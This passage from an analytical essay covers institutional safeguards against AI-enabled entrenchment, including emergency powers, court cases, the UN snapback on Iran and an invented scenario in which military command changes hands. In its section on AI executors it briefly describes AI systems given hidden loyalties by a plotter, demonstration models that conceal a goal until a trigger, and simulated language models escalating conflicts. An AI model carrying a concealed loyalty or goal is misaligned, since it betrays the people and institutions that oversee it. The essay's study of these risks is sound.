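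Condé could say that voters had approved the change, while the soldiers had no such claim. But the union's highest body is an assembly of sitting heads of state and government, some of whom have also outlasted their term limits. They are independent of any one leader but share an interest with all incumbents. The union can act against an incumbent when the breach is plain, as it did in December 2010, when it suspended Côte d'Ivoire after Laurent Gbagbo lost an election and refused to leave. But most gradual forms of entrenchment don't involve such a plain breach.

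### Companies that refuse

A company that supplies AI to a government could also act as an executor, by refusing to support certain uses. Anthropic tried to keep that power in early 2026, when the US military was using its Claude models on classified networks. It asked the Pentagon to agree not to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that it had no interest in doing that or in using weapons that operated without human involvement.

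When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage or compromise military systems. Pentagon lawyers argued that Anthropic's staff might disable the model or change its behaviour before or during a military operation they disapproved of. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once it was running on the classified network, and that the designation punished it for its views.

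In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

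The government's argument deserves weight even from people who fear entrenchment. Voters did not elect Anthropic's managers, and managers who could stop a president from misusing the army could also stop a lawful president from defending an ally, or demand concessions for not doing so. Premise 5 requires an executor whom the leader cannot overrule, which is what the Pentagon called a danger. Anthropic asked for much less than control over operations, because its two limits were in the terms it offered before any sale, and the Pentagon could have declined those terms and bought elsewhere without imposing the designation.

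A company is also a weak executor because the government can buy elsewhere. Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work, which it said included protections against the same two uses. Even if every company held to its limits, the government could use a model with published weights. Rozenshtein gives the example of DOGE, whose staff used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download Llama.

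### AI systems as executors

Designers could have an AI system monitor the indicator and carry out the response. It would have no career or family to protect, and it would not lose its nerve. But its loyalty would depend on its developers, and a plotter among them might have made it loyal to someone else.

Davidson and colleagues think hidden loyalties could spread. A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's staff with obedient AI systems could direct them to build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until a certain condition occurs.

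Capturing the people who carry out a response takes a lot of work, because each one has to be persuaded or replaced separately. If copies of one AI model carry it out instead, they share any flaw or loyalty the model has, so anyone who captured one copy would capture them all.

### Many executors instead of one

The usual answer to all these weaknesses is to have several independent parties carry out the response. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, with no single person directing enough of it to stage a coup. Kornbluh, writing about safety rules for AI companies after the ruling on dismissals, proposes letting citizens sue to enforce them and letting state attorneys general enforce federal requirements.

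Suppose that an entrencher has a 30% chance of capturing any given executor, that each executor has a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly setting off the response, and that these chances are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the entrencher can block the response | Chance of a wrongful response in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One executor | 30% | 5% |
| Five, any one of whom can act | 0.2% | 23% |
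| Five, three of whom must act together | 16% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of five officials act makes capture almost impossible but more than quadruples wrongful responses. Requiring three to agree nearly eliminates wrongful responses but only halves the risk of capture, and the three need time to consult one another. Any one of the five might therefore safely be given the power to delay a contract for a week, but not to remove a president.

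The assumption of independence matters more than the number of executors. If there is also a 20% chance that a single act would capture all five at once, the entrencher's chance of blocking the response rises from 0.2% to about 20%, and adding more executors would barely reduce it. One Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, for example, probably ended the protection of the leaders of dozens of agencies at once. Similarly, five AI suppliers would offer little more safety than one if they had all built their systems from the same compromised model.

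American elections are the best example of many executors who really are independent. States and thousands of local offices run them, and the president appoints none of the officials in charge. In January 2021 Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Joe Biden's margin in the state. Trump has said he was raising concerns about fraud and that the call was perfect. Raffensperger told him the count was right, and Trump had no power to fire him.

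The same arrangement lets any one local body cause trouble. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify the results of a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, though they had no evidence of a miscount. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify, and they did so four days after refusing. The delay did little harm because the court acted quickly and the commissioners obeyed.

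This independence does not cover the powers an AI-enabled entrencher would most want. A state official can refuse to alter a vote count, but cannot stop a federal payment or cancel an order to the armed forces.

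## The danger of fast measures against political actors

An executor strong enough to stop a president's payments could also stop an opposition party's. Civil liberties lawyers raise this objection to most emergency powers, and it is especially strong when a measure can take effect without anyone deciding to use it. An innocent person might lose money or an audience before any hearing. An incumbent might deliberately trigger the measure to hurt rivals. Automated systems might also react to one another and escalate a dispute before anyone could intervene.

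### Punishment before a hearing

In January 2022, truck drivers and their supporters drove to Ottawa to protest against Covid vaccine rules and stayed for weeks. Hundreds of vehicles blocked the city centre. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the bridge that carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, the first under a 1988 law. An order made the next day required banks to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of anyone taking part in the prohibited protests.

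According to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. On 21 February the police told the institutions those people no longer appeared to be involved, and the government ended the emergency two days later, nine days after declaring it. The RCMP, Canada's national police, said in its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) that the list covered "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and vehicle owners or drivers who refused to leave, and that it had never given banks a list of donors. A police superintendent told a parliamentary committee that officers had first phoned a number of people, many of whom said they were staying (transcript on openparliament.ca).

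These phone calls were the closest anyone got to a hearing, and the order did not guarantee a call. Banks also had to work out for themselves which other customers the order covered. A lawyer for the Canadian Bankers Association told the committee that banks had frozen a small number of accounts belonging to people who were not on the police list. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry that the law requires after an emergency, found the freezing appropriate. But he said it was unjust for people to lose access to their accounts because a spouse was at the protest, and that there should have been a clearer way to get an account unfrozen (The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*).

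The government's defence is that ordinary means had failed. Police in Ottawa were outnumbered, protesters ignored injunctions, and tow-truck drivers refused to help. On the morning of the declaration, police seized 14 firearms near the blockade at Coutts, Alberta, and later charged four men with conspiracy to murder. The Attorney General of Canada argued that "The Proclamation worked." Police cleared the blockades within a week and arrested 196 people in Ottawa.

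It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the frozen accounts. Police had removed the protesters from the busiest bridge the day before the declaration and had found the weapons using ordinary search warrants. None of the four men was convicted of conspiring to murder, though all were convicted of lesser offences. In Ottawa, the emergency powers also let the government compel tow-truck drivers to help.

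Courts have since ruled against the government twice. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge held that the declaration was unlawful, though he said he might have agreed with it had he been at the cabinet table. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that result. According to its summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws were inadequate. The court also found that the protest ban violated freedom of expression, and that making banks disclose customers' information without a warrant was an unreasonable search. The government points out that the court did not find the freezing itself to be a breach.

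The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, with written arguments due into May 2027 (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, docket, 2026). The accounts were frozen for about a week, but the courts will have taken more than five years to settle whether the emergency was lawful. Faster measures would widen that gap unless the courts also became faster. Software that matched licence plates, faces and bank records could apply the same order to thousands of people within an hour, without a police officer phoning them first.

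Brazil's electoral court acted even faster in October 2022, ten days before a presidential run-off between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It adopted a rule giving online platforms two hours, or one hour around polling day, to obey its orders to remove false claims about the election. Fines started at 100,000 reais (about $19,000) for each hour of delay. Once the full court had ruled against a claim, the court's president could extend the ruling to identical posts without a new case, which is close to an automatic response.

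The prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, asked the Supreme Court to suspend the rule as censorship, and the court refused within days. Justice Edson Fachin reasoned that in the short time before a vote, false news could fill the whole public space and stop people from choosing freely. On this view, restrictions on speech before an election need to be fast because a correct ruling afterward would be worthless.

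The same reasoning works against the court, because a candidate cannot use a post that is restored after polling day. On the day it adopted the rule, the electoral court voted four to three to stop a company from releasing a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the run-off. Justice Cármen Lúcia said that censorship must not return to Brazil under any pretext, but voted for the delay as an exception. The measure was temporary, but when the film could be released a few weeks later, it could no longer reach people before they voted. Freezing a bank account does less lasting damage, provided the owner can still pay for essentials such as rent.

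Events after the election suggest the judges were right to see a danger. Bolsonaro's supporters, many of whom believed the vote had been stolen, stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential offices in January 2023. In 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, which he denies. But the riot happened despite the removals, so it is weak evidence that they helped. Romania's judges went further in 2024 by annulling a whole election on evidence that is still in dispute.

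### A trigger in the incumbent's hands

Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States, made the classic case for acting against democracy's enemies before they win. His essay *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) argued that fascism was more a technique for winning power than a set of ideas. He argued that fascist parties exploited democratic tolerance, using free speech and elections to gain the power to abolish both, and that reasoned argument would not defeat them because they appealed to emotion. Loewenstein wanted democracies to ban such parties and their private militias, and to limit basic rights temporarily if necessary.

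Loewenstein's essay catalogued the laws that European countries had already passed against fascists, but gave much less attention to who should apply them. He trusted liberal-minded people to use these powers with discipline. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, because a government that bans its enemies will say they are enemies of democracy whether or not they are.

West Germany adopted the idea after the war but allowed only its Constitutional Court to ban a party, at the request of the government or a chamber of parliament. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and, after almost five years of proceedings, the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, which it found hostile to the constitution but too weak to achieve its aims. An automatic rule based on a party's programme would have banned the NPD.

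Thailand shows how badly a court can serve as a safeguard. Its Constitutional Court dissolved the party leading the elected government in 2008. In 2020 it dissolved Future Forward, a new party popular with young voters, over a loan from its leader. Move Forward, the successor party, won the most seats in the 2023 election, but senators appointed by the former military government blocked its leader from becoming prime minister. In August 2024 the court unanimously dissolved Move Forward and banned its executives from politics for ten years because the party had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy.

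The court's defence closely resembles Loewenstein's. It held that the campaign amounted to an attempt to overthrow Thailand's system of democracy under the king, and that the law required it to dissolve the party. But Move Forward had proposed to change a law through parliament, which is what parties exist to do. The dissolution removed the party's best-known leaders but did not destroy the movement, because the remaining legislators joined another party within days.

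In July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup, and more than 250 people died resisting it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, saying that the state had to root out the network responsible. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports that his government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 and closed 1,500 civil groups. Under the simple model used earlier to compare errors, this would be a correct alarm because the coup attempt was real. But that model is based on the assumption that a response to a real attempt hits only the people behind it, and Erdoğan's response hit others too.

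*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tested whether Turkey was typical by studying 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It combined V-Dem's expert ratings, which show 54 episodes of substantial democratic decline, with records of declared emergencies, and adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If four in every 100 declined in ordinary conditions, seven in every 100 would decline under an emergency.

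The exact figure is uncertain, since the first edition of the same study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy, but estimating how much the emergency added to that risk would require the same figure for declines without one.

The larger problem is that emergencies may not cause the democratic decline. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may declare emergencies because they are convenient, in which case the declaration is a symptom. A war or a wave of riots could also produce both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which signals an illness and may also make it worse, but their data cannot show whether emergencies are a symptom of decline, a cause of it, or both.

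Later work suggests that the reason for the emergency matters. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) examined 170 countries and found that emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest went with weaker democratic institutions, while those declared over natural disasters went with stronger ones. It found no effect for emergencies over terrorist attacks. The improvement after disasters was about a fifth of the 0-to-1 scale for electoral democracy, which is too large to attribute to a declaration alone. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* likewise linked abuse to domestic man-made emergencies but not to natural disasters. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, the opposition could investigate the government, and the emergency rules were better designed.

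These results are discouraging for measures aimed at entrenchment, because such measures would respond to a man-made, political emergency, the kind associated with decline. Peltz's findings offer some hope that good rules help, but someone plotting to entrench themselves would try to weaken the courts and the opposition first.

Rozenshtein's work on AI and presidential power gives another reason to expect more emergencies. In the past, he says, emergency powers were limited because wars and crises ended. AI could make the threat permanent by giving foreign adversaries cheap ways to attack power grids and banks. In one of his scenarios, a president responds to an attack within hours by monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one. The president's own AI systems might eventually assess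 the threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

Rozenshtein expects judges to defer to the president, as American courts usually have, though he names exceptions such as *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. Since his October 2025 lecture, Canada's appeal court has declined to defer, which Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) contrasts with a norm of "reflexive deference" in common law countries. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court also struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency statute, one of Rozenshtein's examples. But the first of those tariffs had been in force for about a year, so the ruling does not refute his point about speed.

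If an incumbent can trigger the measure, the harm in the earlier model rises sharply. That model had about 20 accidental false alarms in 1,000 months, and entrenchment had to be 28 times as bad as a wrongful response to justify acting automatically. Those 1,000 months would also contain about 20 four-yearly elections. Suppose that in five of them the incumbent deliberately triggers the measure against the opposition, at a moment when it does ten times the usual harm. Entrenchment would then have to be about 97 times as bad. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how deliberate misuse can matter more than error, because an incumbent can choose the most harmful moment while accidents happen at random times.

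### Automated systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by roughly 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report by the two US market regulators traced the crash to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

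High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program treated this heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, so it sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

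Each program worked properly and followed a rule that made sense on its own, but together they caused a crash that nobody intended. The crash took minutes, and experts were still arguing about its causes years later. The exchange where the futures traded disputed the regulators' account that the large sale was to blame. US prosecutors later charged a trader near London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists doubt that he caused much of the fall.

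Another automatic rule stopped the slide. When the futures price had fallen far enough, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. A pause doesn't always work, and China's circuit breaker in 2016 had the opposite effect, but no human could have stepped in during those seconds.

Such a spiral grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each responds with a measure 1.2 times as severe as the last, the measures will be about six times as severe after ten exchanges. If each responds at 0.8 times the severity, they will have shrunk to about a tenth. Officials have ten days to notice whether the measures are escalating if there is one exchange a day, but only ten seconds if there is one a second.

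Military analysts worry about the same pattern between autonomous weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, described how a "flash war" could start if rival systems reacted to each other's moves faster than commanders could follow. Rozenshtein describes a cyber version, in which a US military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid, classifies it as a rehearsal for an attack and strikes back under authority officials granted in advance. Within three minutes of the first probe, it has disabled part of a foreign country's air defences, and the president finds out only afterwards, at breakfast.

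Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In a war game that RAND published in 2020, human players commanded imagined autonomous forces, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. A 2024 study led by Juan-Pablo Rivera put language models in charge of simulated countries and found that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably. Those models were much weaker than today's, and neither exercise shows how often real systems would behave this way.

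There are also arguments for automatic responses. Ships already need automatic guns because a missile leaves a crew only seconds to react, and a machine does not fire out of fear. Leaders may also find it easier to hold back when they lose machines rather than people. After Iran shot down an unmanned US drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether designers program their systems to match or exceed an opponent's actions, or to wait.

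Domestic safeguards could interact in the same way if both sides in a constitutional conflict had them. For example, one rule might suspend a security ministry's funds when it sends forces to a state capital without the state's consent. The ministry might have its own rule, written against insurrection, that takes control of state computer networks when somebody cuts off its funds. The state might then respond by closing its airports to federal aircraft. All three steps could be lawful and happen within a minute, even if the ministry had sent the forces to help with a flood.

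### Whether waiting is safer for the opposition

Defenders of fast measures rightly reply that doing nothing also harms innocent people. While Canadian officials waited, Ottawa residents endured weeks of horns and exhaust fumes, and factory workers lost wages. Canada's government makes a version of this argument, saying the appeal court's standard would force it to settle for weaker measures in a crisis, because no one could have known where the next blockade would appear. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association disagrees, saying that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break", in an emergency, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

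The reply is stronger for entrenchment, where the opposition is usually the first victim. Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, on 19 March 2025, four days before his party confirmed him as its presidential candidate. The day before the arrest, his university had cancelled his degree, and Turkish presidents must have one. The government says the courts are independent and the case concerns corruption. İmamoğlu denies the corruption charges. He was still in jail a year later. If the charges are political, every month of delay helped Erdoğan.

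But the earlier comparison already included this harm as part of the loss from entrenchment, so it is not an additional reason for speed. A fast measure also might not protect people like İmamoğlu. To free him, it would have to bind the police and prosecutors who were holding him, and a government that controls them would have little reason to obey it, though it could easily carry out a fast measure against him.

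The reply therefore works best for measures that an incumbent cannot use against opponents. A rule that stops officials from striking a candidate off the ballot in the last months before an election protects whoever is out of power, and if it is triggered by mistake, voters have one more name to choose from. But a rule that lets officials freeze accounts, remove posts or dissolve parties favors whoever holds office when it is triggered.

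Limiting fast measures to office-holders does not remove the danger entirely, because opposition politicians hold office too. In South Korea, a trigger that suspended any institution found to be obstructing the government could have shut down the opposition-led National Assembly before it voted to end martial law.

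## Automatic holds and faster deliberation

Much of the case against automatic responses concerns what they do once triggered, and a response that only pauses something for a few days does far less harm when it is wrong. A trigger that only paused South Korea's martial law decree, for example, would have left the Assembly free to meet. Another approach leaves the whole decision to people and tries to help them reach it sooner. Both avoid the choice between an automatic response and a deliberated one.

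### What a hold needs

A hold keeps the status quo in place until someone decides. A legislature writing one must specify which act triggers it, what stays frozen, who reviews it and by when, and what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline. The last is easy to forget. If the hold lapses without a decision, a leader can defeat it by keeping the reviewers from meeting, but if it continues, the reviewers can block a lawful government by refusing to meet.

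Existing law contains several devices of this kind. One is a stay, which blocks an act until a court or similar body has ruled on it. US procurement law has one that binds the executive. If a losing bidder protests to Congress's audit office soon after a contract award, usually within ten days, the agency must tell the winner to stop work, even without a judge's order. The office then has 100 days to rule. In April 2021 two companies protested against NASA's choice of SpaceX to build a Moon lander, and NASA suspended the $2.9 billion contract for three months, until the office rejected the protests. An agency can override the stay, but only by stating in writing why the work cannot wait.

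After Congress created this rule in 1984, the Reagan administration told agencies to ignore it, arguing that an office answerable to Congress could not halt the executive's contracts. The administration backed down in 1985, after a federal judge upheld the rule and Congress threatened the attorney general's budget. A legislature could write a similar rule for any contract that changes whom armed robots obey. An objection from a set number of legislators would stop the work until a court ruled. The stay would have to last through the appeals to be of much use, as the ballroom litigation showed.

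### Powers that lapse

A second device ends a power unless someone renews it. Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known design in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. He feared a cycle in which each attack would bring repressive laws that outlasted the panic. His design would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

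Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising majorities. Repeated votes make politicians and the press ask again whether the emergency is necessary. Detention without the usual evidence damages a person's life more the longer it lasts, so extending it should need more support. A governing party can use an emergency to win elections by calling its critics unpatriotic, which is harder to do when the emergency depends on the critics' votes. A president who knows the next vote will be more difficult has a reason to use the powers with restraint.

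How well this design works depends on who must renew the emergency. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president extends it, and for more than four decades presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Ackerman thought the act needed radical revision but that a constitutional amendment had no chance, so he suggested putting much of his scheme into an ordinary statute. That would make it much weaker against an entrencher, because a president with a bare majority in Congress could get the statute repealed as soon as the 60% vote came due.

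Even in a constitution, the rising majorities would stop only some governments. In March 2022, after a wave of gang killings, El Salvador's Assembly approved a state of exception by 67 votes out of 84, or 79.8%, and then renewed it every month. Ackerman's rule would have ended it at the 80% step, after about seven months, unless the government found one more vote. Many Salvadorans would have regarded ending it as a mistake, because President Bukele's government credits the measure with a collapse in the murder rate. Since the 2024 election, his party and its allies have held 57 of the 60 seats in an Assembly that the party had made smaller, and that 95% majority is enough to pass every step.

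A legislature can also let an emergency lapse but keep the emergency powers. France ended its two-year state of emergency in 2017, but just before it expired, parliament wrote several of the powers into permanent law, including the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. To prevent this, the higher majority would have to apply to any law that recreates the emergency powers, and someone would have to judge which laws do.

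Against AI-enabled entrenchment, the greatest weakness of Ackerman's proposal is the first two weeks, when the executive holds sole power. Ackerman assumed that the executive would be responding to the danger, but an executive trying to entrench itself might need no more time than that. A stay on irreversible acts during that period would help. For instance, the president could deploy troops but not change who commands them afterwards. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge 2004) rejects the underlying idea that grave peril calls for leaving the ordinary Constitution behind. This objection is strong when the danger comes from the head of government, since any official emergency regime offers that person a lawful route to extraordinary power.

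### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

A third device, the reversed default, puts a measure into effect unless a body votes against it. The UN Security Council used one on Iran in 2025. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the European Union, and the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. A new resolution would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, and Russia or China would probably have vetoed it.

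The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* dealt with this by having the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than whether to reimpose them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the lifting of sanctions, and if no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. Britain, France and the United States could each veto the resolution to make sure the sanctions returned, and a Russian or Chinese veto would have had the same effect. The state that had complained could stop the process by reporting that the issue was resolved. The arrangement expired on 18 October 2025, so a complaint after mid-September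 would have come too late.

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. France's representative said that since 2019 Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted inspections. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors on 9 September, which Russia called serious progress. France replied that Iran had still not taken the concrete steps it had asked for, such as disclosing the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

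On 19 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote and abstained. Four members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, without anyone needing to use a veto.

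Russia, China and Iran say that none of this had any legal effect. Russia's diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy set out its reasons in advance in a note to the UN, *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025). He argued that a complaint could reach the Council only after a joint commission, and if necessary ministers or an advisory board, had tried to settle the dispute. The commission, he said, had never started that process. He also argued that the European governments had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal by failing to lift their sanctions as promised in October 2023. On this view, Iran's breaches were a lawful reply to the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. He added that the resolution contained no way of lifting the sanctions a second time, so they could last indefinitely.

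The wording favours the Europeans on the first point. The resolution makes a notification the only condition, and merely "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own procedures beforehand. It does not say whether a state that has broken the deal may complain about another. This gap had already caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States claimed that it could still restore the sanctions after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution named it as a participant and gave it what its letter to the United Nations (2020) called "a fixed right". Britain, France and Germany were among the many governments that rejected the claim, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. The drafters had avoided a dispute about facts by requiring only that a state believe there had been a breach, but the parties then disputed which states could act on that belief.

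UN officials treated the sanctions as back in force in 2025 and restored the list of people and companies subject to them. But the committee that supervises the sanctions has barely functioned. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. It raised no objection to 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. It approved neither a US proposal to update the sanctions list nor the eight experts the UN had proposed as monitors, apparently because China and Russia were opposed.

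The dispute also spread to unrelated business, as the Council's members could not agree on who should lead any of its committees for 2026. After eight months, the elected members called this the longest such delay in the Council's history (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate, though the panel had never had any members (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). A year earlier, the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the return of sanctions by whether such a panel could be recreated. By that standard, their return has failed so far, though states that accept the sanctions can still enforce them.

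The reversed default stopped vetoes from blocking the one step it covered. Appointing a chair, approving experts and renewing their mandate still needed the usual agreement, so vetoes could block each of them. The drafters could have kept the monitors in place until the Council voted to remove them. The returned sanctions have no end date, and any permanent member can veto their removal, so the reversed default did not create a hold.

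### Deciding faster

The alternative is to leave the decision with legislators and judges but shorten the time they need. How much time this can save depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a legislature takes 28 days to respond to a threat: five to notice it, four to convene, nine for research and drafting, six to debate and vote, and four to carry out the decision. AI tools that made research and drafting ten times faster would cut the total to about 20 days, and a rule that let members meet within one day would cut it to about 17. Most of the remaining time would be spent noticing the threat, debating and voting, and carrying out the decision.

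The simplest reform is to let the legislature meet without anyone else summoning it. When a French president takes emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution, parliament meets automatically and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly. Ackerman points to Germany's constitution, which sets up a joint committee of both chambers to act when an attack prevents parliament from meeting. A small committee can assemble faster, but a plotter could stop it with fewer arrests. Members could vote remotely instead. Tunisia's legislators did so in 2022, and the president responded by dissolving parliament.

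Courts can act only if someone is entitled to sue, and some constitutions guarantee this. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law even if it has not injured them. The US Congress tried something similar in 1996, when it passed a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The law gave any member of Congress the right to challenge it and sent appeals straight to the Supreme Court. Six members sued the day after it took effect. The Court ruled in under six months, but it held only that the members could not sue because they had suffered no personal injury. A year later it struck the law down in a case brought by New York City and others who had lost money. The fast procedure worked, but Congress could not create standing just by declaring that its members had it. It would have to write rules that, when broken, injure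 someone who can then sue.

Courts can also act within days. In December 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court halted Florida's recount of presidential votes one day after the state's highest court ordered it. It heard arguments two days later and ruled the following night. The quick ruling settled the election, but the majority limited its reasoning to that case, saying the general problem was too complex.

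Many legislators and judges already use AI. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders report that 20% of US state legislative staff said they used it by the end of 2024, and that the French government had built a model to help parliament handle amendments. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), they think such tools could free members from relying on lobbyists to draft bills. They warn that members who use AI mainly to turn their party leaders' policies into law will hand their own power to those leaders, and they do not want one company's product to dominate the courts. To match the executive's tools, a legislature would also need access to the military and intelligence files the executive holds. Without them, even an excellent model would be of limited help in deciding whether a president's claim of a foreign attack is true.

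Faster tools would not remove the limits on how quickly people can deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to adopt AI tools for collective decisions early, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow those decisions down. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People with so little time could delegate more of their thinking, but they would then be approving decisions more than making them. *The Chancellor Trap* raises the same worry about officials who work from machine-drafted files. A legislator who reads a two-page summary at 3 a.m. and votes at 4 has met the formal requirement but may have contributed little to the decision.

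Some work can still be done quickly without harm. Finding the contract clause that specifies whom a weapon obeys takes no judgment, so a machine may as well do it in a second. Legislators are most likely to discover that an alarm is false when they hear the government's explanation and ask questions that its lawyers did not expect. Reforms should speed up the work that takes no judgment and use the time saved to hear and question the government.

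### A weekend in which command changes hands

An invented case shows how these designs compare. A country's armed forces rely on AI to run their drones, guard robots and supplies. Each system contains a list of the officers whose orders it accepts. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the president orders engineers to replace every list with the president's name alone. They change one-sixtieth of the systems each hour and will finish at 6 a.m. on Monday. The president says that foreign hackers have broken into the normal chain of command. After an hour, an outside auditor sees the change in a contractor's log.

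Under the discretionary system, the auditor can only notify the legislature. Under the fully automatic system, the law suspends any president who takes sole command, and the vice-president takes over. Under the third system, the contractors must stop the change and restore the old lists, and the legislature has 72 hours to review the hold.

| Time | Discretionary system | Automatic sanction | Hold with review |
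|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 7 p.m. | The auditor phones the speaker; 2% of systems have changed | The president loses office | Contractors stop the change and restore the old lists |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Party leaders disagree about the hacking claim; 25% have changed | The president calls the suspension a coup, and army units take sides | Judges examine the president's evidence in private |
| Sunday, 2 p.m. | The legislature opens; 73% have changed | A court hears the president's challenge | The legislature opens; nothing has changed |
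| Sunday, 6 p.m. | It votes to reverse the order; 80% have changed | The army is still divided | It votes on whether to uphold the hold |
| Monday, 6 a.m. | All have changed, unless the engineers obeyed the vote | The outcome depends on the army | The old lists remain, or the change has resumed lawfully |

Most of the delay in the discretionary system comes before the session opens. If members had been nearby and ready to vote, as they were in Seoul, they could have acted by about 9:30 on Friday evening, when only 6% of the systems had changed. But they would have had almost no time to find out whether the hacking was real.

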